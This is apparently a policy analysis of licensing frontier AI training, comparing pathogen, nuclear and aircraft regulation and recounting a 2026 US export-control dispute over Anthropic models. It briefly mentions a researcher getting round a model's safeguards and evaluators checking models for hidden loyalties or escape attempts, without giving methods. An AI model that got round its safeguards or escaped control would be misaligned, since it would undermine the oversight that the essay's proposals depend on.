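People who care equally about preventing catastrophe can disagree about how many developers there should be. Suppose, for illustration, that each developer has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophic accident and a 5 percent chance of trying to seize power. Suppose also that each rival has an independent 50 percent chance of stopping such an attempt.

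| Developers | Chance of at least one catastrophic accident (percent) | Chance that someone seizes power (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | 14 | 4 |
| 6 | 26 | 1 |

With more developers, an accident is more likely because any one of them could cause it, but a successful seizure of power is less likely because every rival would have to fail to stop it. In reality, developers use similar methods, so the same fault could appear in all their models, and some rivals might join a seizure instead of resisting it. In the race models, each developer also becomes more reckless as the field grows, which would make accidents rise faster than in the table.

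Gan's 53, 75 and 81 percent are estimates of the risk of losing control of AI, and Armstrong and colleagues also model an accident. Neither model includes a company or government that keeps control of its AI and uses it to rule everyone else, which is close to what Howard and Ball fear. By the definition used here, such a dictatorship would count as a catastrophe only if it caused mass death, because some humans would still be in control. Many people would consider a permanent dictatorship nearly as bad, even without mass death.

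A regulator could address both dangers by placing independent evaluators inside the leading companies to look for hidden loyalties in models and signs that a model might escape control. The commenter's badly run office probably couldn't do this. It might still keep newcomers out, which would leave fewer developers that could have an accident but also fewer that could resist a rival or a government.

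## Would development move to other countries?

A national licensing rule slows only the developers it covers. If American companies have to wait for permission to train and Chinese companies don't, the Chinese companies will keep training, and some customers and researchers may switch to them. An American company might also train in a country without the rule. This shift abroad can cancel the benefit of licensing, because a catastrophe that starts in another country can kill just as many people at home.

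Slowing one country's developers lowers the total risk only if it avoids more danger at home than it adds abroad. Suppose a license prevents some dangerous training at home, a share x of that training happens abroad instead, and foreign runs are r times as dangerous. The share of the benefit that survives is

1 − x × r

If 30 percent of the training moves (x = 0.3) and foreign developers are twice as dangerous, 40 percent of the benefit survives. If they are four times as dangerous, the result is −0.2, so the license raises the risk. Foreign runs that would have happened anyway don't count toward x, although they may become more dangerous if a less careful developer takes the lead and encounters each new fault first. x can also be negative if foreign developers slow down because they have less to copy.

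Nobody has measured r. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, did not stop it from helping with cyberattacks. That suggests Moonshot takes less care over release, but not necessarily over training. The Hugging Face breach, meanwhile, came from an American company's internal test.

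### How far ahead is the United States?

The AI Futures Project estimated in August 2026 that the United States led China by about four to eight months. It thinks China would need a year to catch up if the United States halted, which is longer than the lead because Chinese developers rely heavily on American models and methods. If they needed 12 months to cover four to eight months of American progress, they would be moving at one third to two thirds of the American pace.

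The group concludes that the United States can gain at most a year or so by slowing down on its own, and that doing so slows China too. The table shows how this might work if the United States has a six-month lead. In the last column, China's pace falls along with America's, reaching half its current level if American development stops. That relationship is invented, but it fits the group's two estimates.

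| American pace | Months until China catches up if its own pace doesn't change | Months until China catches up if it slows too |
|---|---|---|
| Complete halt | 6 | 12 |
| Half the current pace | 12 | 24 |
| Three quarters of the current pace | 24 | 48 |

In the last column, the United States can give up 12 months of progress before it loses the lead, whether it stops for a year or slows slightly for four. If China doesn't slow, the United States can give up only six months. A single two-month licensing delay would be well within either limit. But a two-month delay to every model, which would slow U.S. progress to three quarters of its normal pace, would eliminate the lead in two to four years.

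These figures depend on the size of the lead, and other measurements of it from 2026 differ. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and fitted a single scale of capability to 35 models' results on 16 benchmarks. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek about eight months behind the American frontier. On the tests DeepSeek chose, its model matched American models that were only two months old. DeepSeek conceded a gap of three to six months in its technical paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

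The choice of test explains much of the difference. On a well-known set of graduate-level science questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent and DeepSeek 90 percent. On an unpublished test in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language, CAISI found that GPT-5.5 scored 78 and DeepSeek 44. The unpublished test is probably the better guide, because developers can't tune a model for it.

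America's AI lead over China looked smaller in July, when Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one set of coding comparisons. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared that the gap had gone, and State of AI reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index reached nearly the same conclusion. But the British and American testers found Kimi K3 far behind on cyberattacks. That result is less certain than it sounds, because CAISI based the model's score on only 41 tasks, all about exploiting software flaws.

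Four to eight months is a reasonable estimate of the American lead from this evidence. It is close to Epoch AI's four-month gap between open-weight and closed models, and to the seven months that CFR cites from other estimates. The true lead could be longer, because these tests compare released models and American companies use their best models internally first. The claim that China would need a year is much less certain, because America has never halted development.

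Some officials think the United States can't safely give up any of its lead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says American companies must stay ahead because their lead is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The objection is stronger if the lead is already gone, because any slowdown would then put China in front. Even so, American developers could learn from China's leading models, many of which are open-weight.

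The AI Futures Project replies that the United States can speed up again if Chinese dominance becomes imminent, and that China might choose to regulate its own companies in the meantime. The first reply depends on officials noticing the threat in time. In spring 2026, they would have had to choose between one test in which DeepSeek was eight months behind and others in which it was two months behind.

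### Would thieves take the lead anyway?

A lead is worth much less if a rival can steal the model. Suppose an American company is six months ahead, but Chinese agents copy each new model a month after it finishes training. The effective lead is one month. If licensing delays the company by two months but makes it secure enough to prevent the theft, the effective lead rises to four months.

The AI Futures Project uses this argument to defend slowing down. It says American security is now so weak that racing to superhuman AI could give China the same abilities almost immediately. It therefore raises the possibility, without predicting it, that slower development with a rapid effort on security would leave a larger lead when it matters most.

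AI companies have a lot of security work to do. Security Level 5 is meant to stop the most capable governments, but in September 2024 Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no company met even level 3, which would probably stop organized criminals and disloyal employees. Companies may have improved since then.

A government could require companies to protect their models without slowing their training, which would keep all six months of the lead. Delay helps only if a model worth stealing would otherwise be ready before the security work is finished. If that model is 12 months away and the security work will take 18, a six-month delay would give the company time to finish it. If the security work will take four months, the delay wastes part of the lead. The LessWrong commenter's badly run license would use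 up part of the lead without necessarily making any model harder to steal.

Security also does little to stop rivals from distilling a model or hiring the researchers who made it. But a government that steals a model still needs chips to run it, so it gains less from the theft if it has few chips.

### Where could the training go?

Some Chinese companies have already moved training abroad because American rules keep them from buying the most advanced American chips. They train their models in data centers in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that earlier rules already required licenses to export chips to about 40 countries, or anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China. But Chinese companies could still rent those chips in foreign data centers.

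The November 2026 rule on remote access closes part of this gap. Data centers that already serve such customers at large scale have 90 days to obtain a license. Exporters also need licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). It is too early to say how well the rule works. The episode shows that training can move when a rule leaves a gap, and that a government can respond if it controls the chips.

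An American developer would find it easier to move. The new requirement for those five countries exempts companies headquartered in the United States if they file monthly reports, according to National Law Review. If a training license covered only runs in the United States, such a company could ship chips to Malaysia and train there. The government also dropped a control on exporting model parameters that it had never enforced, so the company could move the finished model across borders more easily.

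Congress could prevent this by licensing the company wherever it trains. The chip rule already works similarly, because it depends on where a customer's parent company has its headquarters. To avoid the training license, an American developer would then have to move its headquarters as well as its training, and it would lose its exemption from the chip rule. It could still look for a country where chips need no license, but the rule lets officials extend the requirement to more countries.

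The largest runs would also be hard to move physically. Belfield expects that a run in 2030 could need tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses. Many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, whereas the sensitive goods used in nuclear programs each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He accepts that controlling chips would matter much less if algorithms improved a lot or developers could spread a run across many sites.

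The United States could also require every model sold there to come from a licensed run, at home or abroad, so a developer that left to avoid the license would lose its American customers. This rule would have little effect on developers that make their money elsewhere, or on open-weight models, which people can download without buying anything. It might also give customers outside the United States another reason to prefer foreign models, which can already be cheaper. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 cost less to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

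Stopping American companies from relocating therefore looks easier than dealing with developers already abroad, especially if those developers stop needing American chips. Nvidia's H200 is the best chip China can buy with a license, but Bessent says China has ordered few because it wants to build its own. He thinks China is probably many years behind. Asia Times (2026) reports a consensus in China that more restrictions will only push its companies toward self-sufficiency.

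### Licensing in more than one country

Belfield proposes to deal with leakage by linking national licensing to an international system. Each country would first require developers to tell the government about very large training runs, later to submit a risk assessment, and eventually to get approval before training, as some dangerous biological experiments and rocket launches already require. An International AI Agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would check that each national system met a common standard.

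A Secure Chips Agreement would give countries a reason to join by allowing only those with a certified system to import the most advanced chips. Each chip would have a unique identity in a registry, and inspectors would carry out random audits. They could also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, which would have to respond within a set time. A late response might mean the chip was being used for a secret training run.

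This plan would reverse part of the problem with a national license, because a developer that moved to a country without licensing could not get advanced chips there. Moving would slow it down more than staying. But the plan depends on the chip-making countries acting together, and China has less reason to join as its own chips improve. Belfield expects the plan to take years or decades, as the nuclear system did.

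The AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement could provide years, perhaps decades, of extra time, but would be harder to enforce than a national rule. A government can tamper with equipment in its own data centers or hide computing power, both of which would be difficult for an American company under inspection. The two countries would also have to agree on auditors. If they reached a deal without preparing for it, each might temporarily have to shut down most of its AI chips to satisfy the other.

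### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have restarted formal talks on AI, but neither government has announced any limit on training. They held an official meeting in Geneva in May 2024, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. President Trump and President Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to begin talks again, according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Xiao, who works at a Tsinghua University research center, argues that the two countries can cooperate on safety in practical ways while they compete.

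The first session took place in September. After Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a direct channel for reporting AI incidents, in statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Bessent said in November that he also expected the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests could eventually help each country check the other's licensing, but for now the two governments would only be exchanging advice.

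When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed, according to Bessent, that AI should never start a major military operation without human involvement. Neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. An agreement to limit training would need much more checking than this one, because a country that secretly trained a stronger model could gain a lasting advantage.

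Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports, citing the Chinese state news agency, that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. According to ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*, Trump told other Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it. While Trump holds that position, an American training license would almost certainly have to start as a national one.

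Four days earlier, the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and India, had signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains. A group like this could form the core of Belfield's chip agreement, but its members would first have to agree on rules for training.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where Britain takes over the group's presidency. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes the G20 will adopt a pact on common AI standards when it meets in Manchester in November 2027, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of a Politico report. Few people know what the pact would contain, and it would need American and Chinese approval.

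## What has licensing done elsewhere, and could governments do it well for AI?

The American government has never licensed an AI training run, but for decades it has licensed laboratories, reactors and aircraft that could kill many people. These licenses are required before the dangerous activity begins, and researchers have tried to work out how this requirement affected cost, pace and safety.

### Dangerous pathogens

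In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by phone from a microbe supplier. He had opened his account with false letterhead for a laboratory that was really his home. No law stopped him from owning the bacteria, and he eventually pleaded guilty to wire fraud. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) describes the licensing system that grew out of the case. Morse co-chaired the committee that drew up the system's framework, so he knows it well but isn't neutral.

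A US rule that took effect in 1997 required laboratories to register before they sent or received any of 42 listed pathogens and toxins, but not if they only kept them. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores that infected 22 people and killed five. The FBI asked for a list of every laboratory that held anthrax, but the list was probably incomplete because laboratories that only kept it didn't have to register. Congress closed this gap in 2001 and 2002. Laboratories then had to register to possess a listed agent, staff had to pass a government background check, and officials could inspect the premises. By the end of 2012 more than 400 facilities and 13,000 people had approval. A training license could have a similar gap if it covered only new runs, since officials might have no record of dangerous models that companies had already trained.

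In a 2010 study that Morse summarizes, Dias and colleagues counted the research papers produced per million dollars of funding before and after 2002. They used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules don't cover, as a comparison.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
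| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

If research on all three would otherwise have followed the same trend, something specific to the regulated organisms multiplied the cost of an anthrax paper by about 3.7 and of an Ebola paper by about 1.5. Morse warns against blaming the rules for the whole increase. The study didn't account for the kind of research being funded, or for the rising cost of laboratory animals and high-containment work. The sudden increase in funding after the attacks could also have raised the cost per paper by itself, if laboratories spent the money on buildings and equipment first.

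A costly license may not slow a field down if funding rises at the same time. After 2002, the government spent far more on anthrax and Ebola research, and the number of papers rose markedly even though each one cost more. New scientists entered the field, although many soon left. More institutions took part than before, so the work did not become concentrated in a few places. Funding for AI is growing in much the same way, so a license could make each frontier model more expensive without reducing the number of models.

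The rules did slow some work. More than 20 percent of researchers surveyed in 2004 and 2005 said the rules affected collaboration, and about 40 percent said they had spent research money on security upgrades. International collaboration declined for anthrax but not for Ebola. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* describes how government agencies added their own stricter programs on top of the national rules. Yet in a later survey that Morse cites, 93 percent of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents.

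It is much harder to say whether the rules made anyone safer. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories reported 639 possible releases and 88 possible losses, but no thefts. Investigators confirmed only one loss in 3,412 shipments, and the FBI concluded that a shipping company had destroyed the package. Nobody has comparable figures from before the rules, so the record can't show how many thefts the rules prevented. People with some training can also collect many of the listed organisms from nature. The anthrax in the 2001 letters presumably came from a federal laboratory, which could easily have gotten a license to hold it.

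Officials did improve the system as they learned. At first they applied the same controls to every listed agent, which made legitimate research on the milder ones difficult. In 2010, 13 years after the first rule, an executive order required them to identify the most dangerous agents, and they chose 13 for extra requirements such as three physical barriers and an intrusion alarm.

### Nuclear power

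Nuclear power is the usual example of a technology that licensing made too expensive. For most American reactors, the utility needed a permit to build the plant and then a separate license to run it, and the second step could ruin the company. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion and never entered commercial operation, because state and local officials refused to take part in an evacuation plan and the utility agreed to close it. The regulator later introduced a combined license that settles most questions before construction. For the same reason, an AI developer would rather be refused a license before it trains a model than after.

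*Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that American reactors became several times more expensive per unit of capacity between the late 1960s and the years after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Regulators ordered changes while plants were half built, so contractors had to redo finished work. But costs rose much less in France and fell in South Korea, and both countries license reactors too. These figures leave out interest, which is much of the cost of delay. A utility that has borrowed $5 billion at 8 percent pays $400 million in interest for each year of delay.

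People still dispute how much of the increase in nuclear construction costs the regulator caused. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that 72 percent of the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. Safety rules and falling productivity on building sites each explain part of that. Critics of the regulator can answer that productivity fell partly because the rules kept changing, and the cost records don't separate the two causes.

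The slowdown in reactor building also had several causes. The regulator approved no new reactors between 1978 and 2012, but for most of that time utilities weren't asking for any, because electricity demand had slowed and borrowing had become expensive. In 2012 it approved two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, but they opened about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate of $14 billion. The company that designed them went bankrupt during construction.

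Opponents of AI licensing focus most on what utilities built instead of nuclear reactors. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90 percent of the time produces about 7.9 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. Our World in Data, a research publication, puts deaths from coal at about 25 per terawatt-hour, nearly all from air pollution, and deaths from nuclear power at 0.03, including Chernobyl and Fukushima. At those rates, a coal plant built in place of the reactor would kill nearly 200 people a year. A modern coal plant would kill fewer, and a gas plant fewer still. Kharecha and Hansen (2013) estimated that nuclear power prevented about 1.84 million deaths worldwide between 1971 and 2009 by replacing fossil fuels.

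If licensing was a main reason that utilities chose coal, it probably caused far more deaths than it prevented. Even so, that doesn't show that licensing raised the risk of catastrophe. Coal kills people steadily and in small numbers, whereas the regulator's job was to prevent meltdowns, and its strict rules may well have made them less likely. Similarly, an AI license could cause deaths by delaying a medical discovery and still make the worst outcome less likely. It would raise the risk of catastrophe only if whatever replaced the licensed training could itself cause a catastrophe, as a reckless developer training abroad might.

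### Aircraft

Aviation has the best safety record of the three. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new aircraft design, which usually takes five to nine years, before an airline can carry passengers in it. According to the AI Futures Project, the FAA allows a catastrophic failure a chance of at most one in a billion per flight hour. Barnett and Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. Certification contributed to this improvement, along with better engines, better training, air traffic control and the investigation of every crash.

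A new design also takes a manufacturer much longer than a change to an old one, because the parts that stay the same may only have to meet older rules. In 2011 Boeing decided to update its 737, which the FAA had first approved in 1967, instead of designing a new plane. The new version, the 737 MAX, had larger engines that changed how it handled. Boeing added software that relied on a single sensor and pushed the nose down when that sensor showed the plane climbing too steeply.

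Boeing had a strong reason to make the software look minor. If pilots had needed simulator training for the MAX, Boeing would have owed one customer, Southwest Airlines, $1 million for each plane. The House Transportation Committee found that Boeing employees had discussed how calling the software a new function could lead to more certification work and training. The pilots' manual didn't explain the software. Faulty sensor readings set it off on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

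The FAA spent five years reviewing the MAX, but it relied on Boeing's own employees for much of the checking and didn't fully understand how the software had changed. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

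The LessWrong post that used the MAX as a warning about AI was therefore right about the incentive. If a license takes months for a new model and days for an update, companies will apply for updates whenever they can. Adding up all the computation behind a model, as the FRONTIER Act would, removes the easiest way to exploit this difference, but a company could still describe a risky new training method as routine. The MAX is also evidence against the idea that longer reviews make products safer, since five years of delay didn't help when officials were looking at the wrong thing.

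### What is different about AI

Aviation engineers can bend a wing until it breaks and measure how often a part fails, but there is no agreed test that shows an AI model is safe. The AI Futures Project uses a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month to illustrate a limit for AI companies. Per hour, that is about 14,000 times the FAA's limit, for a far worse event. Even so, the group thinks companies might find it extremely difficult to stay below 1 percent once AI systems are rapidly improving their successors.

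In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has spent much of his career studying drug approval, and Carson Ezell examine whether a similar system would suit frontier AI. They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must carry out certain experiments and the government decides whether to grant a license based partly on the results. They argue that a simple version of it suits frontier AI badly. The product is hard to define when a company keeps modifying it and other companies build on top of it, and some of the possible harms are so unfamiliar that nobody can reliably estimate how likely they are.

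AI changes faster than the things governments are used to licensing. Officials have to review the pathogen list every two years, and a frontier developer may release several models in that time. In June 2026, Ball thought that a safety standard written the next day might be irrelevant by September.

Regulators also learn a lot from accidents. After the second MAX crash, they grounded the fleet for 20 months, and Boeing changed the software. Regulators couldn't learn this way from a permanent loss of control over AI, because nobody would be able to investigate it afterwards. They also couldn't withdraw an open-weight model, because people would already have copies. Smaller failures such as the Hugging Face breach can reveal faults before a larger one happens, but an AI regulator would still have to refuse some runs on evidence that an aviation regulator would consider weak.

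### Nineteen days in June 2026

The closest the United States has come to licensing frontier AI was a dispute over two finished models. It began with *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. The order officially ruled out licensing and told agencies to design a voluntary system within 60 days. A developer could ask whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model," and the director of the National Security Agency would decide using classified tests of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The developer could then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it, and help choose those partners.

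Trump was due to sign a nearly identical order in late May but cancelled after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and others lobbied against it overnight, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* says that earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days with a model instead of 30, and that the final order has no criteria for choosing trusted partners.

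The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model. But that sentence limits only that section. Another part of the order preserves every agency's existing legal powers, and the Commerce Department already had the power to control exports.

Commerce used it ten days later. According to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, a researcher at Amazon had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, and Amazon's chief executive had told the government. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a license before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, a closely related model with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work. The Straits Times'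 *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report based on a copy of the letter, says the letter threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

The export rule in the letter applied to foreigners anywhere, including Anthropic's staff in the United States. The letter reached the company at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at such short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

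The government retreated in two steps. On 26 June it let selected American organizations use Mythos 5 and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. On 30 June it dropped the license requirement, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with officials on standards for future releases and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Anthropic also added classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* reports that some ordinary coding requests would go to an older model for a few weeks while Anthropic reduced false alarms.

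Ball expected officials to refuse every general release until they had a safety standard, and in Hyperdimensional he doubted that they could write a good one soon. He knew nobody in the administration who had worked on frontier AI. Officials had hired someone who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic to run CAISI, the government's AI testing center, but dismissed him within days. The center's staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis.

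He was right that there was no published standard, but Fable 5 came back without one. The government and Anthropic negotiated instead and finished in less than three weeks, which is quick compared with the waits for aircraft or reactors. The process is hard to repeat because the next applicant can't look up what Anthropic had to prove. Anthropic said that if the government treated every narrow bypass of a safeguard this way, it would essentially halt new releases by all frontier developers. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but no published rule distinguished its case from others.

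Officials stopped something quickly, which even a badly staffed office can do. Deciding what would make a model safe enough takes more expertise, and Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google had only just started work on a common way to grade the severity of such bypasses. The choice of legal tool also did harm by itself. The claims that an AI model falls under these laws and that giving someone access to it counts as an export are both novel, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*.

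The restriction provides little evidence about delaying training, because Anthropic could start new runs throughout the 19 days. It came closest to affecting development by banning foreign employees from using the two models, which may have slowed for two weeks any research that depended on them. There is no evidence yet on whether the new classifiers reduced the chance of a catastrophe, but they resulted from a condition that the government attached, not from the wait.

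The episode also shows how a licensing power could be abused. Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public a few weeks earlier, so it was poorly placed for a long fight. Sam Altman, whose company limited access to GPT-5.6 at the government's request, said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but objected to the government picking the customers. There is no proof that officials meant to favor anyone, but because they gave no reasons or criteria, it would be hard to prove either way.

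### The case against trusting governments

*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* (2023), by the pseudonymous LessWrong writer 1a3orn, makes a more detailed argument than the post about the 737 MAX. Its main concern is that officials will regulate the wrong dangers, because they are likely to choose ones that are easy to describe and check. Companies will then move their safety staff onto those dangers, whether or not they matter, and the rules will be hard to change once researchers know better. On this view, a bad rule does harm because it takes staff away from work that would have improved safety.

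This challenges the LessWrong commenter's view that even an incompetent license would help, and Gan's model can be used to estimate roughly how much harm a bad license could do. In his main scenario, a two-month pause lowers the risk from 75 to 69 percent. If the same rule also made safety research a quarter less productive throughout the period, because researchers spent their time on irrelevant tests, the risk by his formula would be about 82 percent, higher than with no rule at all. A productivity loss of only about a tenth would cancel the benefit of the pause. A company with 100 safety researchers would lose that much if 10 or 11 of them did nothing but useless compliance work.

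The calculation applies only if safety researchers do the paperwork. If a company hires lawyers to do it instead, or moves people from capability research, the loss disappears. A regulator could also ask for tests that a careful company would want to run anyway.

In *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), Maxwell Tabarrok worries more about governments' motives than their mistakes. He argues that governments have poor incentives to prevent a global or long-term disaster, because foreigners and future generations don't vote and politicians care about the next election. Governments also compete for military power, and they built nuclear weapons, which remain one of the main threats to humanity. He expects a state that controls AI to protect favored companies and pursue military uses.

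The events of 2026 partly fit his description. Trump dropped the May order after industry leaders complained, and the June restriction was about national security. But the government imposed that restriction within days of a warning, against the wishes of a very valuable American company, which is not what one would expect if industry fully controlled it. Officials seem to react to dangers they can see, such as a tool for cyberattacks, but it is less clear that they would act on one that has not happened yet.

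Guha and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, worry more about feasibility. A licensing office needs a standard and people who can apply it, and in their view both are in short supply for AI. A government could pass a licensing law quickly and still have too few people able to judge applications.

### Building the office first

Carpenter and Ezell have doubts about copying drug approval for AI, but they suggest that governments learn from weaker forms of AI regulation and from better tests, which might later make approval workable. Approval rules can also create knowledge that wouldn't otherwise exist, because companies have to run experiments to get a license. Drug makers, for example, run large trials mainly because regulators demand them.

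The pathogen rules developed roughly this way, beginning with registration for shipments, expanding to cover possession, and only later separating the worst agents from the rest. An AI regulator could start by requiring notice of large runs and placing evaluators inside companies, then gain the power to refuse runs after a few years of experience. Some of the groundwork exists. CAISI already compares the abilities of American and Chinese models, and Anthropic agreed after the June dispute to give the government access to models before release and put resources into joint safety research.

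The weakness of this plan is that it may take too long. The period when the AI Futures Project thinks slowing down matters most could begin between 2027 and 2030, so if the office needs 13 years to mature, as the pathogen rules did, it will be too late. A government that expects AI to advance that quickly has a reason to accept a crude rule now, provided the rule does little harm when officials run it badly.

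The FAA failed badly on the 737 MAX, yet flying was still far safer than it had been 40 years earlier. The failure shows that licensing is imperfect, but to show that it is worse than no licensing, critics would need to know what Boeing would have built without a regulator.

### A wait, a safety case or a limit on computing

A license that only delays training delays safe and dangerous runs equally. Suppose ten developers apply and one of the runs is dangerous. A two-month wait would delay all ten, and the dangerous run would then go ahead. An office that judged safety cases perfectly would refuse the dangerous run and delay none of the others.

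Officials make mistakes. If they had a 60 percent chance of catching the one dangerous run and wrongly refused 10 percent of the nine safe ones, they would on average prevent 0.6 dangerous runs and lose 0.9 safe ones. Most people would accept that if the danger was a global catastrophe. But if officials couldn't tell the two apart and refused 10 percent of all runs, they would prevent only 0.1 dangerous runs and still lose 0.9 safe ones. A safety case is therefore only as reliable as the test behind it, and testing is where AI is weakest.

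The AI Futures Project has compared several ways to slow AI development and prefers a limit on risk, if a government could run it well. Several outside groups would have the same access as a company's employees, and each would estimate the chance that the company causes a catastrophe over a coming period. The company would have to keep a weighted average of the estimates below the limit. It could do this by slowing down, but unlike a flat delay, the limit would also reward it for choosing a safer training method, watching its AI systems more closely or withdrawing one that misbehaved.

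A simpler proposal limits what companies do with their chips. They might have to use at least 70 percent of their computing to serve outside customers and 25 percent for published safety research, leaving 5 percent for making models more capable. Raising the customer share to 100 percent would amount to a pause. Auditors inside each company would check how it used its chips. Companies would also have to agree not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data, since they could otherwise use their customers to get around the limit.

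These shares don't reflect whether a particular model is dangerous, and they slow careful and careless companies equally. But an auditor can count chips far more easily than estimate the odds of a catastrophe. A training license with a compute threshold has the same advantage in determining who must apply, but loses it when an official has to decide whether to approve the application.

| Rule | What officials have to judge | How closely it follows the danger | Room for favoritism |
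|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wait after giving notice | Whether the run is above the threshold | Hardly at all | Little, if the wait ends automatically |
| License with no deadline or criteria | Anything they choose | Hardly at all, unless they are experts | A great deal |
| Minimum shares of computing for customers and safety | How the company used its chips | Loosely | Little |
| Only older models allowed in AI research | Whether a task counts as AI research | Better, since it slows fast progress most | Some |
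| License that depends on a safety case | Whether the evidence keeps risk below the limit | Closely, if the assessors are right | A great deal |

Requiring officials to approve a safety case is the most precise rule, but also one of the easiest to abuse. The AI Futures Project points out that a government can't use a general limit on computing to punish one company it dislikes, because the limit applies to every company. A company might bribe officials to ignore a violation, but investigators could check its computing records against the limit. A biased judgment about a safety case would be much harder to expose, since the official could claim to have weighed the evidence honestly.

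Companies would also press the assessors to find their models safe, and the group doubts that it is easy to build an institution that resists this pressure. A company could also meet the limit every month while neglecting research that takes years to produce results, or ignoring the danger that a thief or a rival will copy its model. The group warns that a poorly run system of this kind could displace cruder rules that are harder to game.

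The FAA estimated that the 737 MAX would have about 15 future crashes and still left the planes in service. An estimate is useful only if somebody has to act on it, so a law would need to specify what happens when a company exceeds the risk limit.

A simple waiting period would be harder to abuse if it had a fixed length, started when the developer gave notice and ended automatically unless officials published a reason to object. American merger law has a similar waiting period, usually 30 days. Such a rule would also burden developers less, because they could plan around it. The worst design is a license with no deadline, no criteria and no duty to give reasons, which is neither as precise as a safety case nor as fair as a wait that is the same for every developer. The letter that Anthropic received in June came close to this design.

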